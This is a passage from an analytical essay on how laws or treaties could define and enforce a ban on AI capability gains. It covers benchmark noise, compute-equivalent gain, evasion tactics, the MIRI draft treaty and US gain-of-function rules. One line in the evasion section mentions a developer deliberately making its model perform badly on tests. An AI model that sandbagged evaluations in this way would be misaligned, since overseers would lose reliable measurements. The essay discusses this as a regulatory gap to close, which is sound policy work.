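where p is the share of tasks the model solves and n is the number of tasks. On a 500-task benchmark with scores near 70%, this comes to about 2.05 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a larger error, √(2.05² + 2.05²), or about 2.9 points, because both scores are uncertain. To be significant at the 95% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 times that error, which is about 5.7 points. A rise from 70% to 74% would not be enough.

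Real agents' scores vary about this much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, settings and agent software ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Across identical runs, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning the models' built-in randomness down to zero did not remove the variation. The researchers concluded that many published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

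A regulator with access to the models can detect differences much smaller than 5.7 points. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so Miller recommends comparing their results task by task. If the correlation between those results is 0.5, the required difference falls to about 4.0 points. Repeating the runs helps more. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of what Bjarnason and colleagues found, averaging ten runs of each model would reveal a difference of about 1.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) supports this approach, because it found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions.

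But ten runs of each model would show only that the new model is better at those 500 tasks. A defence lawyer could fairly reply that the law forbids a gain in capability, not better performance on 500 particular programming problems. A regulator should also be wary of the error bars in developers' reports. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

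Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, usefully distinguished between models for about four years, and expects SWE-bench Verified to do so for about two. By July 2026, the best models were scoring 96 to 97% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 97% can gain at most three more points, even if it becomes far more capable, so a regulator relying on this benchmark would miss the improvement.

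### Loss, task length and compute-equivalent gain

Training loss is not close to any such limit. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. If two methods use the same computing power and the same text, the difference in loss is a fairly precise measure of which method is better. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, training small language models for 50,000 steps each. Adding three known improvements to a model with about 50 million parameters (internal numbers) cut its loss from 3.799 to 3.656.

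It is hard to know how a statute should treat a fall of 0.143. The number also means little if the developer changes the training text, because some text is easier to predict. Most work after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, aims to improve performance on tasks rather than prediction of ordinary text.

The length of tasks a model can complete is easier for a court to understand. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a fixed success rate, such as half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and found that it explains about 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. But time horizons are too coarse a measure to detect small gains. On the paper's central figures, a method that cut the required computing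 power by a fifth would lengthen a two-hour horizon by only about 18 minutes.

Compute-equivalent gain, g, turns these different measures into one unit. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with the old method, using computing power C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method, also using C, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that the old method would need to match the new model.
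4. Divide: g = C′ / C.

Suppose the old method scores 60% and the new one scores 66%. If the old method would need twice the computing power to reach 66%, then g is 2. Sanderson and colleagues start from the old model's performance instead. They divide the computing power the old method used by the smaller amount the new method needs to match it, which gave a gain of about 3.5 for the three improvements above. The two calculations agree when a method helps equally at every scale but can differ otherwise, so a statute has to specify which one applies.

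A law that bans capability gains also has to name the test used to measure them. Davidson and colleagues found that training a model on human examples of following instructions improved its score on an instruction-following test by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks. Cleaning a model's scientific training data was equivalent to using about 5 times as much compute on science questions and more than 67 times as much on mathematics. A legislature could require an average over many benchmarks, but this would hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. Counting the largest gain on any benchmark would instead make nearly every specialised product illegal.

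### How fast AI software already improves

A sensible threshold depends on how fast methods are improving anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they usually infer it from the capability gains that growth in training compute doesn't account for. Economists infer technological progress in much the same way, from economic growth that extra workers and machines don't account for.

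Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results for different families of models ranged from no improvement to 50-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the best guess at about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Its author, Anson Ho, admitted that his guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its higher estimate by tracking the model that used the least training compute to match each level of capability.

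Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them, and found an improvement of about 3 times a year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a gain of only 1.57 times a year. The last column below shows how quickly progress at each rate would pass an illustrative threshold of 1.25.

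| Estimate | What it tracks | Improvement per year | Time to pass 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, in small controlled runs | 1.57 times | 6 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3 times | 11 weeks |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 6 weeks |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including work after the main training | 10 times | 5 weeks |
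| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60 times | 3 weeks |

These figures measure somewhat different things, so they don't all contradict each other. But a legislator who picked 1.25 would not know whether the law allowed three weeks or half a year of ordinary progress.

The uncertainty is smaller when a regulator tests one method rather than the whole field, because in a controlled experiment the regulator knows what changed. Most of the estimates compare finished models whose makers keep many details secret. Patel and Han's error range for their yearly gain was only 1.49 to 1.65, but they expect the real uncertainty about the training methods to be larger than their error bars suggest, because they could tune only a few settings.

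### Gains that appear only at large scale

Results from a small experiment can be wrong for a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of computing power, f(C), rather than as a single number. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They extended the trend to the training runs of 2017 and estimated a gain of about 77 times.

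Some useful methods look harmful in a small test. Sanderson and colleagues tried two ways of simplifying attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the words in a text to one another. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the changes had compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where a figure below 1 means that a change wastes computing power. In a model with about 110 million parameters, the figures were 0.93 and 0.96, close to breaking even. Both models are far smaller than a frontier system, so the experiment supports the trend but doesn't show how large the gains become in larger models.

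Small-scale tests can also exaggerate gains. The three improvements that produced a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model produced only 1.8 in the larger one. A regulator who prosecuted based on the first result might punish a developer for a gain that largely disappears in real use.

The only certain test is to train a full-size model with the new method, but that would create the more capable model that the ban is meant to prevent. A regulator could instead test the method on small models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to full size. This is probably the best available option, but the result would be vulnerable to challenge in court. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power, and that the relationship between gains and scale might change over that range.

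### When small gains add up

Suppose a statute forbids any single activity with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.25, and a developer makes ten improvements with a gain of 1.2 each. Every improvement is lawful, but if the gains multiply, the total is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The developer can then do with one chip what used to take six. This can happen without any attempt to evade the law, since most research proceeds in small steps.

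Combined improvements often yield less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of 7.9 times from several improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. If the ten improvements overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, their total gain would fall from 6.2 times to about 3.4, still far above the threshold.

A drafter can close this gap with cumulative accounting. Each developer would keep a working copy of its training method from the day the law took effect, and the regulator would compare every later method with that copy. The comparison date should stay fixed, because if it moved forward every January, a developer could gain a factor of 1.25 each year, or about 9.3 over ten years.

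Even a fixed comparison can mislead if models keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains ever larger models with the same modern method, a version of the Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The method's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because the models get larger, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of about 2. A cumulative rule therefore has to fix the amount of computing power in the comparison as well as the old method, or a developer could breach it just by buying more chips.

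The legislature also has to choose whose old method to use as the baseline. If it is each developer's own, a small company breaks the law by catching up with techniques that its rivals have used for years. If it is the best method in the world, the small company can catch up freely, but so can a company with bad intentions, and the regulator needs the leading laboratories' secrets to know what the baseline is. A published benchmark model, trained by the regulator with openly known methods, might be a reasonable compromise. It would lag behind the best methods, though, so the leading laboratories would start out over the limit and need an exemption for what they already knew.

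### Tracing the gain to the activity

A regulator who has proved a large gain still has to show what caused it. A developer's new model may be better because the developer used more chips, a published technique, better data, or its own discovery. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate such causes statistically for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They split performance into the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own advantages, and factors specific to each model.

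At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, so a prosecutor who cited a new record score would usually be citing the result of a larger training run. Models from the same company still differed widely after the researchers allowed for compute and release date. Models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The study cannot show whether a particular model's efficiency came from a new discovery, specialised training or something else, so this kind of evidence could help a regulator decide whom to investigate but would not prove a case.

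An ablation is much better evidence. Researchers remove one change, retrain the model with everything else the same, and see how much performance falls. This closely matches a common legal test for causation, which asks whether the result would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. The regulator would need the developer's code, data and chips to run an ablation, and would face the scale problem again if it could afford to train only small models.

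It is also hard to use ablations to divide a gain between changes that overlap. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of better data alone gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better training methods alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. The product is about 44, but the two together gave only about a 15-fold gain. Nobody can say objectively how much of that gain is due to the data team. A sensible statute would avoid the question by holding the developer responsible for the total gain from everything it did. This works for a company, but not for deciding which employee should go to prison.

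Some capability gains come from the work of several organisations. For example, a university group publishes a method, a company adapts it, and a second company uses the adapted version in a very large model. The university group may not know that the other two exist. A clause that covers everyone whose activity contributed to the gain would make publishing research legally risky. If the clause covered only the last developer, a company could buy its research from outsiders and then dispute who produced the gain.

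If the ban applies only to gains made "by means of automated AI research", the regulator must also prove that AI systems did the work that produced them. METR could only tentatively attribute gains at Anthropic to AI systems. Anthropic's internal threshold requires only that automation be a plausible cause. That standard suits a rule that triggers extra safeguards, but it seems too weak for a criminal conviction.

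### Whether an output-based ban acts too late

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that outcome-based definitions fail because the law can act only after the harm. She was responding to proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If the law waits for that outcome to define the offence, she writes, "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". She wants legislators to ban the earlier steps that make a catastrophe possible, as nuclear agreements do with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

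The outcome in Hernandez's argument is a catastrophe, and a capability gain normally comes before that. After a regulator proves a gain, courts and inspectors are still in place and the model can still be seized. The regulator can forbid the developer to release the model or to use the method in a larger run. A numerical limit on capability gains is arguably one of the early thresholds Hernandez asks for, although her own examples are abilities such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources. Her original argument therefore does not show that the output-based clause fails.

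Inspectors can't confiscate an idea the way they can confiscate plutonium, and an idea can leak. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how better methods could eventually let people train dangerous models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors. Convicting the people who developed those methods would not take that ability away.

Proof also takes time. Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress from their combined capability score. In simulations, detection took two to three months, and the method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration. If software improves tenfold a year, it would improve by a further factor of about 1.8 in three months. An investigation and trial would take much longer.

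This delay matters more when progress comes in large steps. If progress comes in many small gains, punishing an early one can prevent the rest. But Gundlach and colleagues found that one design change, from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale). If the next important discovery is similarly large, the first breach of the ban could also be the most important.

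The threat of punishment can deter developers before any gain occurs, just as laws against killing, which are also defined by an outcome, deter some people from trying. Hernandez replies that companies tend to treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that a ban they avoid 80% of the time is not good enough for this danger. Heavier penalties would help deter deliberate breaches, but not breaches by a developer that didn't expect a gain.

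Fixed thresholds also become outdated. A commenter on Hernandez's newsletter version of the essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, proposed banning models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, but GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% in 2023. The commenter accepted that the limits might be too strict and preferred to err on the side of caution, but a law that immediately outlawed existing products would be hard to pass.

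### Accidental discoveries

Machine learning researchers often find improvements by accident. For example, an engineer might repair a fault that has been feeding a model thousands of copies of the same documents, and the next training run might have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4. Any competent engineer would have made the repair, and nobody was looking for the gain, but under strict liability the developer would be in breach as soon as the run succeeded.

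Hernandez defends strict liability for dangerous technologies by pointing to laws that already use it. In European product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. American export controls make it an offence to ship restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. But a business covered by these laws can usually check beforehand, by testing a product before selling it or looking up whether its software needs a licence. A researcher trying a new method generally can't know the size of the gain without running the experiment, and if the gain is prohibited, running the experiment has already broken the rule.

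Under this ban, two teams could run equally risky experiments with equal care, and only the team whose idea worked would be guilty. The only sure way to comply would be to stop experimenting. Some supporters of a ban would welcome that, but a legislature that wants to stop experiments should say so openly rather than make researchers' guilt depend on results they can't predict.

A change can appear to produce a capability gain by chance. If a developer tries 1,000 changes that have no effect and runs a two-sided test on each at the 95% confidence level, about 25 will show a statistically significant gain. A regulator searching the developer's records for breaches would find these false positives. Repeating the tests would rule out most of them, so a statute should require a second, independent measurement before anyone is liable.

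Strict liability is easier to defend when the consequence is an order rather than a punishment. A regulator could require a developer to stop using a method, restrict access to it and give up any profit from it without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Fines and prison could depend on what people did after they learned of the gain. The engineer who repaired the data fault would have to report the result within, say, two weeks, and would commit an offence only by hiding the result or using the method again.

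A reporting rule brings back a mental element, but a fairly manageable one, because proving that a team had seen a test result is much easier than proving why it started the project. The rule also removes the reason honest researchers would have to keep quiet if the law punished the discovery itself. However, a developer could run risky experiments on purpose and report each success as an accident. If the only consequence is an order to stop using the method, the developer's staff still keep the knowledge.

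### Evasions and replies

A developer that expects a test to show a prohibited gain can choose not to run it. Under strict liability, the regulator doesn't have to prove what the developer knew, but someone still has to prove the gain, and the best evidence would have come from those tests. A statute therefore needs to require testing at fixed points during training and before any release, including some tasks that the developer has never seen. A developer could also make its own model perform badly, so it matters who runs the tests.

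A regulator could also compare each model's benchmark scores with those expected for the computing power used to train it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses data from several thousand model versions to estimate the highest score that a given amount of training computing power normally achieves. Estimates based on older models remained accurate for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the highest score for a given amount of computing power kept rising. If developers had to report how much computing power they used, a score well above the estimate would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove a breach, because the score might result from a new discovery or from heavy training on similar questions.

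A company could also delay its tests until the model was already earning money, or until a benchmark was so easy that the old and new models both scored near the top. Deadlines address the first tactic, but the second requires the regulator to replace its tests regularly. The regulator then needs a way to compare scores on different benchmarks, such as the combined score that Ho and colleagues built.

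Developers could also argue about where a gain came from. If the law forbids only "algorithmic" improvements, a company can credit the gain to data, which contributed about three times as much as algorithms in Patel and Han's experiment. Those models were small, and the researchers think selecting data carefully may matter less for large ones. Still, a ban that left out data would miss a great deal, while one that included it would make it risky to buy good textbooks. The drafter might therefore count gains from choosing and processing data but not from licensing more of it.

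Better hardware is a less convincing excuse for a capability gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, against about 3 times for algorithms. A regulator can remove the effect of better chips by counting the calculations in a training run instead of its cost, but this misses methods that do the same calculations faster. Sanderson and colleagues found that FlashAttention, which reduces the time chips spend moving data, cut one training run from 484 minutes to 320. Its compute-equivalent gain was still 1.0, meaning no saving in calculations. The regulator should therefore run the old and new methods on identical chips and record the time as well.

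Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, creates a similar accounting problem. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. The gain is enormous if only the small model's training is counted, but it disappears if the teacher's training is included, as a company under investigation would naturally do. The statute could let the company include the teacher's training for the first small model but not for later ones, since the teacher is trained only once.

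The hardest evasion to counter is discovering a method and not using it. A developer might test an idea on small models, see a clear gain, and store the code until the law changes or a rival breaks it. No large model has become more capable. If the law counts only gains in finished systems, the developer can accumulate methods and use them all in one run. If it counts any gain in any experiment, the small test is already a breach. But a method's effect can change with scale, so nobody knows how much it would improve a large model, and an idea that looked useless in the small test may be the most valuable one the developer has stored. To stop such a method before a large run, a regulator would have to rely on experts' predictions of its effect.

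## Banning research expected to raise capability

An expected-result definition bans research that a reasonable expert would expect, beforehand, to raise capability. A regulator could use it against a method that has worked in a small test but hasn't yet been used in a large run. The regulator has to show what the researchers planned to do and what well-informed experts would have predicted at the time. It doesn't have to prove what the researchers wanted, or wait for a more capable model to appear.

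The fullest draft treaty against superintelligence restricts research by its expected effect on capability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote two versions. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Both cap the computing power used in a training run and restrict research that "would" raise what a run under the cap can achieve. That wording can cover an experiment before it has produced any results, even if the people running it hope it fails.

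Both versions list "improvements" to training methods, so a lawyer could argue that they don't cover a failed experiment, because it improved nothing. But both also require governments to prevent the forbidden research, which they can do only by judging it in advance.

### Two versions of Article VIII

Article VIII from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise a model's capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The November 2025 paper restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. In both versions, an international Research Controls division decides whether governments must ban a type of restricted research or only monitor it.

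| Type of research | Book's version | November 2025 paper | What the change lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement that would raise capability or efficiency | Methods for general-purpose AI that would bring a significant rise toward superintelligence or a dramatic fall in computing power | Small improvements, and methods for specialised systems |
| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and any optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence development outside monitored sites, or that developers optimise to evade the compute limits | For example, training a small medical model across several hospitals |
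| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence | Most academic work on, say, hand-written rules of logic |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same | Little or nothing |

Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It*, the regulator has a fairly easy case to prove. It must show that the work concerns a method covered by Article II, whose list includes model designs, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of data, and that experts would expect some improvement, however small. An engineer who tries to make training 1% cheaper would break the rule if the division has put that work in the banned category. The list leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's internal numbers, so prompting and probably agent software would stay legal.

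Under the paper's version, the regulator also has to prove the size and direction of the expected gain. The paper doesn't quantify "significantly" or "dramatically." Direction may be harder to prove than size, because the regulator must connect an improvement in a present-day model to a system that doesn't exist. A developer can say that its model is far from superintelligence, and the regulator can reply that every general improvement is a step toward it. But if a court accepts the regulator's argument, the direction requirement no longer narrows the ban.

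The small improvements matter because of the paper's own case for restricting research. The first risk Scher and colleagues list is the "fast grind" of algorithmic progress. On the trend they cite, the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. Many small improvements could add up to that, even if none looked dramatic.

Other parts of the agreement would catch some of this. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and inspectors would check that they use only approved methods. A developer who legally discovered a small improvement might therefore be unable to use it in a monitored run, but could use it in smaller runs, which need no approval.

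Scher and colleagues' commentary on the paper's treaty article is broader than the article itself. It describes restricting all research that "might" make AI more capable or more efficient to train. It also includes advances in inference (running a finished model), though the article's clause on algorithms mentions only training methods. A treaty body that consulted the commentary would therefore ban more than one that followed only the article's text.

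### The exemption for specific applications

The paper also exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Suppose a team develops a training method that gives hospitals more accurate summaries of medical records. The book's version restricts the method if it would improve a frontier model at anything, while the paper's version restricts it only if experts would expect it to make models better at other subjects too.

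Many training methods carry over from one subject to another, so the exemption is narrower than the list of examples suggests. A regulator could try the method on an unrelated task, such as programming, and see whether scores rise. But this is only possible after someone has run the experiment, so the regulator would be measuring its result instead of judging what it was expected to do.

The list of exempt applications also includes "scientific discovery", which is awkward because AI research is a science. A system that is good at designing chemistry experiments may well be good at designing machine learning experiments. The draft also doesn't say whether the developer must prove that the exemption applies or the regulator must prove that it doesn't. If the burden is on the regulator, every capability project has a reason to name an exempt application. If it is on the developer, a hospital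 team has to prove that its method won't help anywhere else, which may be impossible.

*The Closing Window* (August 2026) restates the restriction as covering research that would make the treaty's compute threshold less effective. This seems a better test because experts would only have to estimate how much computing power a method might save, not how far it moves the world toward superintelligence.

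### Checking compliance under Article IX

Article IX of the draft treaty deals with verification. Each country would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the restrictions to them and punishes violations. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or work close to it, track where they are employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

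Under *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, inspectors from a new international agency conduct the interviews and audits, and they may also monitor researchers' whereabouts. The November 2025 paper omits this monitoring and assigns the interviews and audits to the United States and China, but allows a researcher's own government to oversee an interview. Scher and colleagues think tracking researchers is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Tracking would be far more intrusive if it extended to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

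An interview can establish that somebody ran an experiment, but it's a weak way to find out what experts would have expected from it. Embedded auditors are more useful because they can see the proposal, the results of earlier tests and the number of chips the company set aside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban. One of them, pre-registration, suits this definition particularly well because researchers submit their plans before they start, which gives the authorities a dated record of the proposal. Almost any good idea looks obvious after it succeeds, so a regulator without that record could easily overestimate what experts would have expected from the experiment.

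Pre-registration only helps with projects that the authorities know about. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 AI chips provide. The draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a lot of useful research could go unmonitored. Checking the methods used in larger training runs would make it harder to exploit the results, unless the developer had a large secret data centre.

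Interviews and employment records also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, although watching them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

### Twelve years of rules on gain-of-function research

No country has enforced anything like Article VIII, but the United States has regulated some biological research in similar terms since 2014. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). It exempted research urgently necessary for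 public health or national security.

The Congressional Research Service confused this with a purpose test almost at once. In *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, it told members of Congress that the pause applied where "the intent of the research" was to enhance a virus. The government's wording would also cover a scientist who expected a more dangerous virus but didn't want one.

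The government planned to settle on a permanent policy in less than a year, but took until 2017. The new framework required an extra review of proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the framework set no standard for what counted as "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Health department officials agreed that it was subjective. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called the criteria well defined, yet the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on how to apply them.

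The 2014 pause affected 21 projects. Between 2017 and September 2022, the department reviewed three proposals under the new framework. GAO concluded that the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The drop doesn't prove that agencies were missing cases, because the pause and the framework covered different research.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) finally defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even without much confidence. Its effective date was 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered that the policy be replaced.

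That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the work could also do serious harm to society. "Seeks" is a purpose test, "achieves" is an output test and "substantial risk" is an expected-result test, so a project that could do such harm is barred from funding if it meets any of the three. The policy keeps "non-trivial likelihood" as its definition of "has the potential", but doesn't define "substantial risk", on which much of the ban depends.

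The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and a new independent review body is running. Guidance to research institutions was due by 17 November 2026, and departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

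SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will add to the confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that such broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

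All of these rules are conditions on federal funding. A scientist who misjudges an experiment can lose grants for up to five years but doesn't go to prison for the misjudgment alone. If experts and officials still can't agree on what "reasonably anticipated" means, a criminal court would have good reason to find similar wording about AI too vague.

### The EcoHealth grant

Researchers, their funder and outside critics disagreed about whether the 2014 wording covered the same experiment. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project included giving WIV1, a bat virus related to SARS, the spike proteins that other bat viruses use to enter cells. In May 2016, NIH staff warned EcoHealth that this might fall under the funding pause.

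EcoHealth replied that the new spikes came from viruses more distantly related to SARS, and that similar hybrids had been less harmful in published experiments. In July, NIH agreed that nobody could reasonably anticipate a more dangerous virus. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

Researchers later infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor the spike attaches to, and those given one of the hybrids became sicker than those given WIV1. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that the result was unexpected, so its earlier decision had been correct. It also said that EcoHealth had failed to report the result right away, as the grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had described the data in its April 2018 progress report, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the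 end of the experiment.

Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the work had met the government's definition all along. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense the rules covered. The hybrids were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

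Part of this argument was about which virus to compare the hybrid with. A hybrid can be milder than SARS and still more harmful than WIV1, so two people who agree about the biology can disagree about whether to expect an "enhanced" virus. AI regulators would face the same problem with a training method that is expected to beat the developer's current one but not the best in the field. The EcoHealth case also shows that it matters a great deal who makes the prediction. NIH relied heavily on the grant holder's reasoning, and the decision became a scandal five years later because the prediction was wrong.

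### How well experts predict results

AI researchers may be no better than virologists at predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The task was harder than a regulator's in one way, because both ideas were serious enough to publish. A regulator would more often have to judge whether an idea will beat current practice, and experts might do better at that.

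Scher also says the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Small tests can lead experts to overestimate or underestimate a method, because its effect can change with scale.

A ban on research expected to raise capability would allow many gains even if experts' forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Suppose that one idea in ten produces a capability gain and that nobody can tell beforehand which one. If the law bans research that "would" produce a gain, and a court reads this as "more likely than not", each experiment is legal. But a laboratory that tries 20 ideas has an 88% chance of at least one gain (1 − 0.9²⁰). The regulator can fix this by judging the research programme as a whole, because the chance of at least one gain exceeds 50% once a programme includes seven ideas. This matters most for automated research, because agents can try hundreds of ideas for the price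 of one human project.

A lower probability threshold, such as "non-trivial likelihood", would cover the individual experiments, but also nearly everything else a machine learning team does, including the nine in ten ideas that fail. A drafter could lower the threshold as the possible gain rises, so that a 5% chance of a tenfold saving in computing power counts but a 5% chance of a 1% saving does not. That would be a sensible rule for a licensing agency, but a jury would find it hard to apply.

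Unexpected advances are the most serious gap in the treaty's wording, because a definition based on expected results exempts them by design. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, and a review panel probably would not have identified their proposal as the future basis of nearly all language models. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about large innovations of this kind because they could arrive with little warning.

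Better forecasting would help somewhat. The same 2025 experiment included an AI system trained to predict research results, which was right 64.4% of the time on questions where the experts did no better than chance. A regulator could run such a system on every registered proposal, but a developer could also use it to find a description of a project that makes it seem unlikely to raise capability.

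### Understated expectations

A developer that wants approval has a reason to sound pessimistic about its research. In its proposal, it can describe a promising method as a routine check, leave out an encouraging pilot test, or cite only the papers in which similar ideas failed. The definition's test is what a reasonable expert would expect, whatever the researchers privately believed, but the expert's opinion depends on evidence that the developer mostly holds.

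The law therefore has to say how much the hypothetical expert knows. An outsider who has read only public research might see no reason to expect a gain, while someone with access to the company's experiment logs would be nearly sure of one. Judging research by what the outsider would expect gives the most freedom to the companies with the most secrets. The law should instead assume an expert who has seen all the developer's records, and require the developer to submit all earlier results on related methods with its proposal.

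Developers might respond by skipping pilot tests to avoid creating evidence that a capability gain was likely. But a company that goes straight to a large run risks wasting months of computing on a bad idea. Regulators could also treat an unusually large run that had no pilot test as a warning sign.

Random audits offer some protection against false statements. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 requires scientists to state in writing whether their research meets the definition, and lets the review body audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If auditors checked the full 25% and recognised every false answer, which is optimistic, a laboratory that lied about ten projects would have about a 6% chance of going undetected (0.75¹⁰). The chance would be 75% for a single lie, so the penalty needs to be heavy to deter it.

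### Stopping and reporting

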